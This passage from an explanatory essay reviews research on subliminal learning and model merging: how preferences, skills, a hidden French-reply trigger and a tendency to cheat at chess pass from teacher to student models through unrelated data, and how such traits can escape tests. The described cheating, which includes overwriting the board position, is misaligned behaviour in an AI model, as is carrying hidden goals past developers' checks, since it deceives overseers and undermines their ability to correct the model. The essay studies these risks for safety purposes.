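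A related effect called phantom transfer can cross between base models. In these experiments, a teacher model that favours something, such as the United Kingdom, answers ordinary requests, and the researchers remove every answer that refers to it. Feng and colleagues report that later investigators found faint traces of the preference in the remaining answers, and that people and AI judges could often recognise them. If so, models with different base models could pick up preferences from the meaning of each other's text, as people do, and careful reading would offer some protection.

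### Skills, triggers and cheating

A preference for an animal is very different from a goal that conflicts with ours. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether more complicated traits can pass between models in the same way. They were concerned about models that cheat whenever they can get away with it or are secretly loyal to some person or government. Because such traits are hard to produce and measure reliably, they used simpler substitutes. Every student model had the same base model as its teacher.

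| What the teacher could or would do | What the student trained on | Student's result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the outputs of a small random network | Word lists and answers to ordinary requests | 0.38 | Teacher 0.92; best straight-line formula 0.27 |
| Count letters in a phrase | Answers to ordinary requests | 59.8% correct | Teacher 95.2%; before training 27.3% |
| Reply in French if the request contains a woman's name | Lists of numbers | French in 23.5% of such cases | 0.0% with a man's name or no name |
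| Cheat at chess | Lists of numbers | Cheating in 58.3% of games | Teacher 100%; before training 10.9% |

The score in the first row is the share of the variation in the outputs that a model explains, so 1 would be perfect. The student could not have known this task beforehand, because the researchers had generated the network at random, and the teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it. The student saw no examples, and Dubiński and colleagues removed all digits and all task-related words from its training data, but it still learned part of the pattern.

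In the letter-counting test, a control student was trained on answers to the same requests from the original model, which had not practised counting. This student scored 26.6%, about the same as before training. Something in the trained teacher's answers must therefore have improved the other student's counting, even though those answers were about other things.

The chess experiment comes closest to the fourth step of the argument. The model plays against a program it can beat only by cheating, for example by overwriting the board position. The researchers altered the teacher's internal signals so that it cheated in every game, then had it continue lists of numbers. Students trained on those lists tried to cheat in more than half of their games and won 43.2%. Students trained on lists from an unaltered model, or from one altered at random, cheated in at most 7.3% of games.

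In these experiments, both skills and tendencies passed through unrelated data, though always incompletely. Most of the experiments gave the student more than the teacher's text. For the random network, the trigger and the chess games, the student learned from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to the 32 most likely next tokens. A developer that distils its own models would have access to these probabilities. The skill at counting letters passed through text alone, but the random network's pattern did not.

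The students also had only one teacher each. If a central model trained on the work of a thousand specialists and one of them cheated, only a small part of the data would come from that specialist, and the central model's tendency to cheat might be too weak to notice. These experiments don't show how much of the tendency would survive. They give more reason to worry about a tendency that all the specialists inherited from the base model or developed in similar training.

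### How easily the effect disappears

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found a meaningful effect in only one of four models when the teacher's preference came from an instruction. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the phenomenon is a fragile side effect of one fine-tuning method.

That method, LoRA, keeps the base model's weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For each table of weights *W*, it learns two much thinner tables, *B* and *A*, and adds a multiple of their product *BA* to *W*. The width of these thin tables, called the rank, limits how many independent directions the change can have. In the experiments by Nief and colleagues, preferences transferred best at intermediate ranks and did not transfer when the researchers trained every weight.

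Feng and colleagues got different results when they adjusted the training step size separately for each rank. Students with the lowest ranks then picked up the teacher's preferences most strongly. After training on 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher that preferred cats, a rank 1 student chose cats 87% of the time, compared with only 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 lists, students picked up the preference strongly at every rank tested and also when all their weights were trained.

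Training longer on the same lists worked less well than training on more lists. Students that went through 10,000 lists 40 times memorised them within a few passes, and at the higher ranks they ended up with a weaker preference for cats than students that went through 25,800 different lists twice. Feng and colleagues suggest that memorising gets harder with each new example, so a student with enough examples does better to adopt whatever simple change produced them all, which here is the teacher's preference. If they are right, the large datasets that developers use for distillation would make the problem worse.

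Nief and colleagues also found that a student's learned preference can depend on the hidden introduction that chat models usually receive before the user's first message, such as a sentence that gives the model's name. A developer who checks for the problem with a different introduction from the one used in training could therefore miss it. One student was trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers with an introduction that called it ChatGPT. It named wolves in 97.9% of its answers with the same introduction, 13.0% with an empty one, and 0.9% with one that called it Qwen.

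So a preference that seems to have disappeared may reappear when the wording is familiar. Feng and colleagues found that the choice of question matters too. Many of their students gave "Qwen" as their favourite animal but still mentioned the teacher's animal when asked for a short story. A developer that tested a merged model with only one introduction and one set of direct questions could easily miss what the model had inherited.

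### Merging safe and unsafe models

Other researchers have merged models that differ in how safely they behave. *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (2024), a survey, cites work in which merging two models that were both trained to be safe produced a less safe one. The remedy was to make safety an explicit aim of the merger, alongside performance. This is weaker evidence about goals than it may seem, because safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse certain requests, and a merger can damage that behavior just as it can damage a skill.

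*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged two models trained to follow instructions, Google's Gemma 3 (12 billion weights) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion), with their own base models in proportions from 10% to 90%. As the base model's share grew, scores on a test of avoiding toxic text fell, then levelled off near the base models' own scores, between about 43% and 60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, and Qwen's stayed between 60% and 62%.

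Here merging changed the models' behaviour but left their knowledge of dangerous subjects much the same. That fits Sotala and Valpola's suggestion that behaviour and knowledge might be separable, but it is an easy case, because both models in each mixture probably had the knowledge already. A harder test would move knowledge from an unsafe model into a safe one that lacked it and check whether the unsafe behaviour came with it.

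The paper also argues that any such mixture is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. The measurements broadly support this for the two models, but it is doubtful as a general rule, since an average of two networks can behave worse than either.

Merging can also make models safer. Fine-tuning on a harmless subject sometimes weakens a model's safety training, and Song and Zheng describe methods that reverse the damage by merging. In the notation of weight changes, if τ(safety) is the change that safety training made, a developer could repair a law assistant by using

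*w*₀ + τ(law) + λτ(safety)

with λ large enough to restore the safe behaviour but small enough to preserve the legal skill. One method they describe, LED-Merging, looks for the units that matter most for safety and those that matter most for the new skill, then tries to keep the two sets of changes from interfering. Other methods use merging to remove unsafe knowledge from a model.

A developer could use the same approach on a central model after each round of merging, if it knew what had gone wrong. The developer can measure whether the model refuses dangerous requests and adjust λ until the model does. But if the model has a goal that it reveals only in rare circumstances, the developer might have no measurement to guide the adjustment.
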